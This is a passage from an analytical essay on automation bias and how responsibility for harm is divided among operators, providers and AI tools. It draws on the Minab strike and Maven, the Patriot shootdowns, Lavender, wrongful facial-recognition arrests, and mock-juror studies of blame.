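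Old photographs can't be the whole explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall and the football pitch were already there by then. So the reviewers either didn't look closely at the pictures or already believed the compound was a base when they looked. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) makes the second possibility easier to understand. A reviewer who started from the outdated entry and didn't compare newer images with older ones would have had little reason to suspect anything.

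### Maven and the human approval

Central Command, the US military's headquarters for the Middle East, created the strike coordinates using this outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

The site also passed through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the software company Palantir. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines radar, satellite and drone images with intercepted communications in a single display. Commanders can use it to list targets, rank them by importance and pick weapons. Here Palantir is the provider and the US military is the operator.

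Torpey, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidate targets, and that Maven's output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. The software had cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Bloomberg's sources said this pace left less time for extra checks.

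Maven's recommendation still needed human approval, and several people or teams could have stopped the strike:

- **Lawyers and reviewers.** Albergotti reports that a fixed site such as this would normally come from a list that military lawyers had scrutinised. Staff would then look at it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack and could ask for a computer comparison of old and new images if something seemed odd. Nobody has established whether they asked for one.
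- **Target vetting.** This optional process checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.
- **Civilian harm teams.** Human Rights Watch (2026) lists advice on the civilian surroundings among the safeguards that US forces had added in recent years. By the time of the strike, Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Torpey, and no such team reviewed the site before the launch.
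- **Senior commanders.** Some of them bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date, CNN reported, and two sources said they did so for "expediency".

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as alerts built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If that is right, the commanders overrode a software warning that the information was old, much as doctors dismiss drug alerts, so their decision was not a simple case of people obeying a machine.

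Other people seem to have made nearly the opposite mistake. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why they expected this. When Maven flagged nothing, they may have assumed the records were sound. That would be an error of omission, like those in Skitka's flight simulator. The simulator's aid was supposed to announce problems, but Maven may never have had the function its users were counting on.

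Both reports could be true, since they may concern different people and different software. Published accounts don't make clear whether the platform with the alerts was part of Maven. They also don't include the number of targets that carried the same warning, so it is hard to judge how reckless it was to bypass this one.

### Rival explanations for the strike

The main accounts of what went wrong come from people who have mostly not given their names, and they appeared at different times.

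| Source | Date | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti | March 2026 | People missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school |
| Sources who spoke to CNN | July 2026 | Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence |
| Officials involved in the Pentagon review, quoted by Bloomberg | September 2026 | Bad intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on Maven |
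| A Palantir spokesperson, quoted by Bloomberg | September 2026 | No evidence that the software was at fault |

Albergotti published less than three weeks after the strike and concluded that the early speculation about AI was wrong. Klare quotes a New York Times report from the same month in which officials blamed "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. The officials who later cited over-reliance had taken part in the review and had six more months of evidence, so their account probably deserves more weight. But outsiders can't read the review to check what they said. An officer might also prefer to blame a contractor's software, and people who worked on military AI might prefer to blame the database.

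The explanations conflict less than they seem to. People made the outdated entry and failed to correct it. Software then quickly incorporated it into a strike plan, and other people assumed that the software would have caught any problem. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the original error, because even an internet search could have revealed the school. That is a fair defence of AI in general, but it does little to defend the system used that day, which evidently either made no such search or made one that nobody acted on.

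The test from the first section, whether the harm would have happened anyway, gives a clear answer for the database but not for Maven. Military experts told Albergotti that a correct entry would have taken the school off the target list. Without Maven, staff would have spent longer on each target or attacked fewer of them on the first day, and either might have saved the school. However, analysts had already reviewed the building several times at a slower pace and missed the error each time.

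In its denial, Palantir said there is no evidence its software malfunctioned, which may well be true. It also said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", which is a claim about Maven's intended purpose. Two people familiar with the contracts partly supported this second claim, telling Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data. On that view, anyone who relied on Maven to catch bad records was using it for something Palantir had never provided it to do.

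Even so, the expectation was understandable. A Pentagon official quoted by Klare praised Maven for replacing eight or nine separate systems with one, and a user could easily assume that a program with access to so many sources would detect when they disagreed. Palantir had a reason to correct its users or add a check for conflicting sources if it knew they believed this. If it didn't know, the case against it is weaker, though a company that works this closely with its customer had plenty of opportunity to find out.

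Palantir later built a similar check. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that new features re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and they have reportedly caught some anomalies. This is good evidence that a check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that the check would have caught the Minab error, particularly if the 2019 note was still in an unconnected tool. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians and so don't get them. If that happened here, the missing check was partly the military's choice.

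The official inquiry could settle some of this, but its findings were still unpublished in late November. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been struck. CNN reported that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further examination. CNN also found that leaders had not ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. The official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that stage.

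The UN-backed mission did not wait for the Pentagon before finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by failing to do everything feasible to verify the target and by going ahead despite knowing of a substantial risk to civilians. That finding concerns the duty of the state that launched the missiles. The duty applies whether the target list came from paper files or from Maven, so over-reliance on the software would help explain the failure but would not excuse it.

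An earlier use of Maven divided the work differently between software and people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor says that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and people mistakenly judged it hostile. The public learned of Maven's part in the strike only in 2026, from a book, so historical case reports may well undercount AI's involvement.

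### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Military operators relied too heavily on automated systems before this kind of software existed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the operators had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong but still acted on its classification of the aircraft as threats.

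Jovchevski and colleagues present this as a harmful example of automation bias. Whether it fits their definition depends on what the crews could see. Knowing that a system sometimes makes mistakes is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that a particular blip is a friendly jet. A crew that had noticed false tracks all week would still have had to decide whether this one was false, and wrongly holding fire could have killed the people the battery was protecting.

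The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to respond. The inquiry criticised the classification rules as far too broad given the weapons Iraq was known to have, and found that training had not prepared crews to recognise false alarms. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed as well. So the crew used the system for its intended purpose and followed its output, roughly as the army had trained them to do.

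The shootdown of the F/A-18 was closer to a machine-executed action. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) recounts that the battery was in its automatic firing mode when an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system then fired without a separate human decision to shoot. The important human choices, about the mode and the launchers, came earlier, and it is doubtful that the people who made them understood that the combination amounted to permission to fire.

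Hurried crews can also go wrong by disregarding a machine. O'Connor compares Minab with the 1988 case of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's computerised combat system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. More trust in the display might have saved the passengers. A general rule that soldiers should trust their systems less would therefore have done harm in this case, although it would have helped in 2003.

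### Lavender and the time to check

The best-known case of hurried approval involves Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of armed groups. In 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about one in ten identifications was wrong. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

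Other writers have called the approvals automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues disagree because their definition of the term excludes people who had no reasonable chance to check. If the analysts had no such chance, the killings that followed from Lavender's errors were "wrongful use or malicious misuse" of the system. Calling the approvals automation bias suggests a flaw in the analysts' thinking that better training might fix, whereas this argument moves the blame up to whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough.

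That seems broadly right. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes about 6,200 hours, or a month's work for 40 people. Not every name would have needed a review, and ten minutes may not be enough to decide whether to kill someone. But on these figures, the shortage of time resulted mostly from decisions about staffing and pace.

However, Jovchevski and colleagues treat the Patriot shootdowns as automation bias, even though the crew had only about a minute. If too little time rules out bias in one case, it should count against bias in the Patriot case too. A better way to distinguish the cases is by who imposed the time limit. An incoming missile leaves a crew about a minute regardless of what the army wants, but nothing comparable forced an analyst to approve a name on a list within 20 seconds. The Minab targets resemble Lavender's more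 closely in this respect, since the site was fixed and commanders chose to attack it on the first day.

The analysts may have been biased as well as short of time. Some might have approved the same names even after an hour, just as the pathologists over-relied on their AI even without a countdown. The 20-second limit makes it impossible to know whether they would have, and the organisation that set the limit can't reasonably use that uncertainty to shift blame to its analysts.

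Operators can use a tool as provided and still commit "wrongful use" in this sense. By Abraham's account, the army had authorised its staff to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data, so an analyst who did so was following instructions. The army also built the system, so it was both provider and operator, and there was no outside company to blame. A finding that the analysts had used Lavender as intended would make the army's position worse.

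### Arrests after facial recognition matches

American police have made a different kind of mistake with facial recognition. The software compares a picture of a suspect, often a frame from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Police guidance commonly calls the result an investigative lead, which officers must confirm with other evidence.

The rule makes statistical sense. Suppose the software wrongly matches one innocent face in a million. A search of ten million photographs would then produce about ten innocent candidates. At most one candidate could be the culprit, and the culprit may not be in the database. A match from a search this large is therefore weak evidence, even though the same match would be strong evidence against someone police already suspected.

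Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit in January 2020 was the first publicly known wrongful arrest based on a facial recognition match. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that year that the Michigan State Police had run a search on a blurry image of a man stealing watches from a shop, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams. In the document they sent to Detroit, the state police warned in capital letters that the match was not a positive identification and did not justify an arrest. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and who picked Williams. Police arrested him outside his home and held him for about 30 hours.

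The line-up added very little evidence, though the detectives could say that they had confirmed the lead. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then chose him for the same reason. A phone record that placed Williams near the shop, for example, would have been independent evidence.

When Williams held the image from the video next to his face, one of the detectives said the computer must have got it wrong. But the document had expressly stated that the computer's result was not an identification. The police had treated a suggestion as a conclusion, which they then attributed to the tool.

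Similar arrests followed. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up, although nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that at least eight Americans had been wrongfully arrested after such matches. It also examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence linking them to the crime. This suggests that the shortcut is widespread, but it doesn't show what share of all searches lead to such arrests, and most departments don't publish the records needed to calculate that.

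### Sorting the cases

In each of these cases, people acted on a machine's output, but the cases differ in whether the operators otherwise used the system as designed.

| Case | Followed the output | Kept the settings | Stayed within the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab | Yes for the recommended target, no for the reported warnings | Unknown | Disputed |
| Syria, 2019 | Yes, but people judged the vehicle hostile | Unknown | Apparently yes |
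| Patriot and the Tornado | Yes | Apparently yes | Yes |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Yes, by leaving it to fire | Automatic mode was on | Yes |
| Lavender | Yes | The army chose them | Yes, by Abraham's account |
| Robert Williams | Treated a lead as proof | Unknown | No |

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado came closest to using a tool exactly as provided, and the British inquiry attributed much of the fault to the classification rules and the training. The Detroit detectives departed most clearly from how their tool was meant to be used, and they bear heavy responsibility because they broke a limit printed on the document in front of them. But by the time of Woodruff's arrest, anyone supplying facial recognition results to police could have predicted that some detectives would ignore the label. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to make arrests based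 only on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. The settlement forbids the steps by which detectives had treated a lead as proof despite the printed warning.

Minab's place in the table depends partly on documents that the public hasn't seen. If Palantir's contract or training materials led users to expect that Maven would detect stale records, then the people who relied on it to do so were using it as provided, and its failure to flag the records was a defect. If the materials ruled this out, those people were using Maven for something it wasn't provided to do, and the remaining question for Palantir is whether it should have noticed this use. The commanders who reportedly bypassed explicit warnings would be responsible for that decision in either case.

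## Studies of whom people blame

Real disasters differ in too many ways to show which details make people blame the operator. The Detroit detectives had a printed warning and plenty of time, while the Patriot crew had poor training and about a minute. Someone who blames the detectives more could be reacting to any of these differences. To separate them, researchers write *vignettes*, short invented stories that are identical except for one or two details. Each participant usually reads one randomly chosen version, then rates each party's blame, divides up the fault or gives a verdict as a juror would. If the answers differ between versions, the changed detail is probably the reason.

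Studies of blame work best when researchers change one thing at a time. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* compared three ways of dividing a legal decision between a person and an AI, but the AI's function, the person's authority and the chances to intervene all changed together. The results therefore can't show which mattered. The study also combined several kinds of responsibility into one score, although someone might think a lawyer should pay compensation without thinking the lawyer behaved badly. Like most research of this kind, it used only stories that ended badly, so it can't show how people judge the same behaviour when nothing goes wrong.

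### Drivers and automated cars

The best-known finding concerns cars that a person and a computer drive together. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2020) gave participants stories about cars with a main driver and a backup driver, each of which could be a human or a machine. In every story, the car killed a pedestrian. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility, apparently on a scale up to 100. The machine's rating combined the car and the company behind it.

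In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who swerved, whether human or machine. In the first study, the ratings were about 86 for a human and 82 for a machine, which is not a significant difference.

In other stories, the car was heading for the pedestrian and neither driver swerved. In both of the first two studies, participants now blamed the human more than the machine. The second study's regression results imply these averages, which put the gap at about 17 points across the two shared arrangements:

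| Arrangement | Blame for the human | Blame for the car and its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Human drives, car is the backup | 73 | 49 |
| Car drives, human is the backup | 70 | 60 |
| Car drives alone | – | 76 |

Participants blamed the machine less when it shared control, which isn't surprising, since they could then blame the human too. But that doesn't explain why they blamed the human more than the machine, whether the human was driving or only supervising. Low expectations of the machine don't explain it either, because participants considered the two equally competent. The gap disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so it may not extend to every kind of accident.

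A person supervising a car that drives itself is also the closest match to an operator who leaves an AI agent running. In Skitka's flight simulator study, people with an automated aid easily made errors of omission. Yet participants in the car study blamed the supervisor who made such an error more than the machine that should have avoided the pedestrian.

Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards the makers of partly automated cars, and that national safety rules may be needed to compensate. They point to a fatal crash in 2016 in which neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver braked for a lorry. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of this. One crash is weak evidence for a prediction about juries, but the rumour shows how readily people look for a careless human.

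### Doctors who accept or reject advice

The car studies describe machine-executed actions. With machine-recommended ones, either accepting or rejecting the advice may turn out badly.

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave a nationally representative sample of American adults a scenario about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

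Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with American and German adults in 2023, and with German doctors in 2023 and 2024. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
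|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Larger dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Larger dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose. That doctor went against both the machine's advice and normal practice, so some of the disapproval has nothing to do with AI. Averaging the rows separates the two influences. In 2020, accepting the advice raised a doctor's rating by about 1.2 points, and giving the standard dose raised it by about 0.7. Americans thought it more reasonable to give five times the standard dose on a machine's advice than to give the standard dose against that advice.

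Tobia and colleagues treat the AI as wrong when the doctor accepted its advice and as right when the doctor rejected it. On that reading, participants judged doctors more harshly for rejecting correct advice than for accepting incorrect advice. (It assumes that the other dose would have worked, which the harm alone doesn't prove.)

In the later American results, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7. For the larger dose, the gap almost vanished, and German adults slightly preferred the doctor who rejected the machine's advice. Views of AI may have changed in three years, though the wording of the question also changed a little. The original finding has held up only for conventional advice, where a doctor who overruled the machine is in a worse position after a bad outcome than one who followed it.

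### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

A series of American experiments asks for verdicts instead of ratings. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the first, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed abnormality in the chest. The radiologist's mistake was the same in every version, but the AI's part in it varied. For the brain bleed, the results were roughly these:

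| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its all-clears were wrong | One third |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

People blamed the radiologist slightly less when the AI agreed with the radiologist, and much more when it disagreed. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and almost always right, so they sympathise more with a radiologist once they know the AI's error rate.

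Another, more respectable explanation is that an alert is a reason to look again, so a radiologist who dismisses one has arguably made a worse mistake than one who had no warning. How much worse depends on how many alerts are false alarms. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only five show bleeding. A radiologist who dismisses 96 alerts has handled 95 of them correctly and one badly, but a jury hears only about the mistake. Jurors would need to know about the other 95 to judge that decision fairly.

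Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study, published in Nature Health in March 2026, in which the AI always found the bleed. The 282 mock jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan either once, after the AI flagged it, or twice, before and after. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in their duty to the patient, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice.

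Looking twice didn't help the patient, because the radiologist made the same mistake both times. But it showed effort and an independent opinion, and jurors evidently gave the radiologist credit for that. The clinicians in Cabitza and colleagues' experiments also decided before seeing the AI's advice, and they often stuck to wrong answers when the advice was right. So having doctors decide first could protect them in court but lead some of them to ignore good advice.

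### The incentive to defer

If people judge a mistaken override more harshly than mistaken obedience, operators have a reason to follow a tool regardless of its accuracy. Suppose, for example, that a doctor thinks the AI has a 45% chance of being right and the doctor's own, different plan has a 55% chance. Suppose also that every wrong treatment harms the patient and leads to a trial, and that jurors find against 40% of doctors who followed wrong advice and 60% of those who rejected right advice.

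| Outcome in 100 such cases | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 55 | 45 |
| Verdicts against the doctor | 22 | 27 |

Overriding the AI is better for patients, but following it is safer for the doctor. More generally, let *a* be the chance of losing in court after following wrong advice, and *r* the chance of losing after rejecting right advice. A doctor who cared only about verdicts would follow the AI whenever:

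probability that the AI is right > *a* ÷ (*a* + *r*)

If the two chances are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the doctor chooses the answer that is more likely to be right. In the example the threshold is 40%, so the doctor would follow some advice that is probably wrong.

Radiology is a little different because the possible mistakes have such unequal consequences. A radiologist who follows a false alert orders an unnecessary scan, which seldom leads to a lawsuit, while one who dismisses a true alert may leave a patient with brain damage. Radiologists would therefore face some pressure to over-diagnose even without AI, and the alert adds to it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo extra tests and suffer anxiety as a result.

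None of these experiments measured whether doctors defer to AI more because they fear a lawsuit. Tacconelli and colleagues think any influence would mostly be indirect, through hospital policies, insurers and professional guidance. Some doctors also expect to be blamed whatever they do. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist predicted that a psychiatrist who trusted the AI would still be blamed for a patient's suicide, while other doctors worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with it. A doctor who expects the same blame either way has no extra reason to defer.

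Still, the experiments support the premise of Martínez Cristóbal's argument that Spanish officials follow risk scores partly to protect themselves. They give another reason to be cautious about high acceptance rates, since an operator may keep a tool's answer because it is easier to defend.

### Blame for AI agents

The medical studies leave out the company that provided the AI. Jurors could find for or against the radiologist, but they could not hold the provider liable. This omission matters because people seem to blame an operator less when the scenario also includes the provider.

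*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested this with stories about AI agents that had different degrees of independence. When a story included a developer, participants' ratings of the human user fell, significantly so where the agent had a medium degree of independence. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed. Participants seem to have divided a fixed amount of blame among the people and judged the AI separately. They also treated a developer who had ignored test results for profit much like one who had never run the tests, so this result gives providers no reason to avoid testing.

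Working with an AI instead of a human colleague may also increase a person's share of the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports four studies, with 1,801 participants, in which a two-member team made a morally serious mistake and it was unclear which member was responsible. Participants held a person more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, apparently because they thought the AI had less freedom to act otherwise. The effect persisted when participants imagined themselves on the team, even though blaming the AI would have been an easy way to avoid responsibility.

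A court can't order an AI to pay damages, so jurors who think the AI was at fault have to assign its share of the fault to other parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) had mock jurors divide the fault twice, first with the AI on the list and then without it. The second column here shows the answer that three participants all gave the first time. The other columns show two ways of redistributing the AI's 15%.

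| Party | AI on the list | Company takes the AI's share | Everyone's share grows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Company that deployed the AI | 40% | 55% | 47% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| AI system | 15% | – | – |

The study uses the third column as its benchmark, on the theory that a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. It calls any of the AI's share that falls on anyone other than the company "blame leakage". In the last column, the company takes only about seven of the 15 points, the user takes six and the victim takes two. If damages were $1 million and each party bore its own share, the victim would lose about $18,000 more and the user would pay about $62,000 more than under the benchmark. The benchmark may not always be fair. For example, a user who tricked the AI into causing the harm has a weak case for making the company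 pay for the AI's part.

Observers tend to blame the human, but people who use AI tools may feel less responsible. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence of this. In one of its studies of self-driving cars, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take back control, even though respondents generally accepted that they were responsible.

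Explaining the AI's advice could make this worse. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with help from an AI, which explained its recommendations to some of them. Greater transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible, and both of these were associated with more such switches. The researchers controlled who saw explanations but not how responsible people felt, so the link between responsibility and switching is only a correlation. If that link is causal, a provider that adds explanations could make operators feel less responsible without making outsiders blame them any less.

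These findings can be partly reconciled with the team experiments. People who imagine a mistake with an AI partner are thinking about responsibility, while people busy classifying prices may not think about it until something goes wrong.

### What operators say about their position

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI at work: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The doctors made the final decision themselves, and overruling the AI was a normal part of their job. The finance workers had much less control. Software approved or refused each loan, and they had to explain the result to the customer, often without knowing the reason. One loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances who applied for loans. One was approved and the other was refused, and the officer could only apologise.

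Lee and colleagues call such workers "explainers-of-record". They have to answer for a decision they did not make and often can't change. Two bankers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical bills or natural disasters, which the bankers had little way to record in the software.

In the management group, people were expected to follow the AI's recommendation. A recruiting director said that picking anything else "feels like the decision that needs defending", which is close to what we would expect from the mock-juror studies. But this pressure doesn't always work. A worker at a chain restaurant said that staff followed the scheduling system for a while after an inspector complained, then went back to doing what they preferred. Their employer could check on them, but they evidently didn't fear the consequences much.

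Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. Almost all the people in each kind of role also came from one industry, so the finance workers' frustration might have as much to do with lending as with AI. A larger project offers some support. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026), whose title is a term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, summarises that project. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and described the results in Harvard Business Review in July 2026. They found that employers expected workers to justify AI decisions that the workers hadn't made. The duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer where workers could not keep learning from the people they dealt with.

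Specialists also tend to want a person to answer for what an AI does. In September 2026, Renieris, Kiron, Mills and Kleppe published the views of a panel that MIT Sloan Management Review runs with Boston Consulting Group. According to SmarterArticles, 21 of the 29 experts who responded agreed that responsible governance will fail if it treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers. Five disagreed and three were neutral. Katia Walsh of the investment firm Apollo Global Management thought treating agents this way might be fine outside high-stakes decisions.

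The panel's organisers recommended naming a human who is accountable for every decision, and also spreading responsibility across the developers and the company that deploys the agent. A company could easily name an employee without spreading responsibility, since putting a name on a form takes almost no effort. An employee with no power to stop the agent is in much the same position as the loan officers. The survey measures selected experts' views on governance, so it can't show whom they would blame for a particular accident.

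### Blame and desert

Vignette studies are reasonable evidence about juries, because their participants come from the same public as jurors. Their results also matter for the many cases that settle, since each side bargains based on what it thinks a jury would do. But real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other before they decide. Courts also can't drop jurors for misunderstanding the case, whereas Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of their participants for failing comprehension checks. Their findings held when they included those people.

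People's opinions about blame don't by themselves show who deserves it, because some of those judgements rest on factual mistakes. If Bernstein is right that people overestimate AI, some of the blame they place on radiologists comes from a false belief about the machine. It would be strange to say that a radiologist deserves more blame because jurors don't know the software's error rate.

People can also mean different things when they hold somebody responsible. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates *answerability*, a duty to explain and justify what one did, from *blameworthiness*, which makes resentment or censure appropriate. A person can be answerable without being blameworthy. A radiologist who examined a flagged scan carefully and had sound reasons to think the alert was false can offer a justification, arguing that the conduct was not wrong. One whose hospital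 allowed 20 seconds per scan can offer an excuse, admitting that the reading was poor but denying blame for it. If a study asks for only one rating of responsibility, participants who want an explanation may give the same number as those who want a punishment.

Some of these intuitions may still reflect a sound principle. But the participants who blamed drivers more than cars were rating the car together with the company behind it, and people at that company decided what the car would do when a pedestrian was in the way. So even if a car can't deserve blame, the driver isn't the only candidate.

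## Moral arguments about dividing responsibility

An operator who causes harm by following a tool's mistaken output can argue that the tool is usually right. The strength of this defence depends on what the operator knew and on how the tool's record compares with the operator's own. The provider's responsibility has to be argued separately, because blaming or excusing the operator doesn't settle whether the provider did anything wrong.

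### When deference excuses the operator

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form because they think the two involve different moral failings. In *weak automation bias*, operators never look at the contrary evidence, which is a kind of negligence. They mean no harm, but the job calls for more care, and a check would have exposed the mistake. In *strong automation bias*, operators see the evidence and follow the tool anyway. They fail to exercise judgement rather than being careless, since they give the tool's answer more authority than their own simply because it came from the tool.

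It only makes sense to call an operator negligent if they could realistically have found the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the right training for the job could have recognised the contradiction by making a full effort, and as inaccessible if the workload or the tool's design made it unreasonably hard to find. A nurse who has a minute per patient is therefore not negligent for missing a contradiction on page 40 of a log.

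Clear examples of strong bias are harder to find. Jovchevski and colleagues point to the pathologists who dropped correct estimates for the AI's wrong ones. But those experts may have forgotten their first estimates, made two weeks earlier, so they may not have knowingly gone against their own judgement. The same article cites a more convincing example, a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Players studied a partner's past choices, formed a view of the partner, and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who thought the partner very likely to let them down, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those who received AI advice to cooperate. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

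Even so, acting against your own conclusion can be reasonable. People do it whenever they take a specialist's word over their own hunch. Suppose that a tool chooses between two options and is right 95% of the time, and that the operator is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the tool is no more likely to fail on the cases that the operator gets wrong. In 100 cases, the results would look like this:

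| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 76 | 19 |
| Tool wrong | 4 | 1 |

The operator's answer differs from the tool's in 23 cases, and the tool's is right in 19 of them. An operator who always defers makes five mistakes, and one who never defers makes 20, so always deferring is the better of those two policies. In four of its five mistakes, the operator had the right answer and gave it up. Each of the four looks like strong automation bias when judged alone, but they result from the same policy that avoids 19 other mistakes.

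If errors are independent, an operator can do slightly better by overriding the tool only on the kinds of cases where the operator is more accurate. Suppose the operator is 99% accurate on the fifth of cases where the signs are unusually clear and about 75% accurate on the rest, for an average of about 80%. In 1,000 cases, always deferring to the tool would produce 50 mistakes, while overriding it only in the clear cases would produce 42.

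These numbers also help separate the mistakes that deserve blame from those that don't. In 1,000 cases, an operator who always defers to the tool gives up a right answer 40 times. About ten of these come from the 12 disagreements in clear cases, where the operator is usually right, so an operator who knows that the signs are clear ought to insist. The other 30 come from about 218 disagreements in which the tool is usually right, so it would be unfair to blame the operator for giving up the right answer in those.

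Jovchevski and colleagues use the example of a loan officer to answer the objection that deference is often rational. The officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular earnings is probably creditworthy. But the officer follows an AI that rates the applicant as high-risk, despite knowing that the AI's data included too few gig workers. Jovchevski and colleagues conclude that the officer's decision, if wrong, was biased, and that low self-confidence doesn't excuse it.

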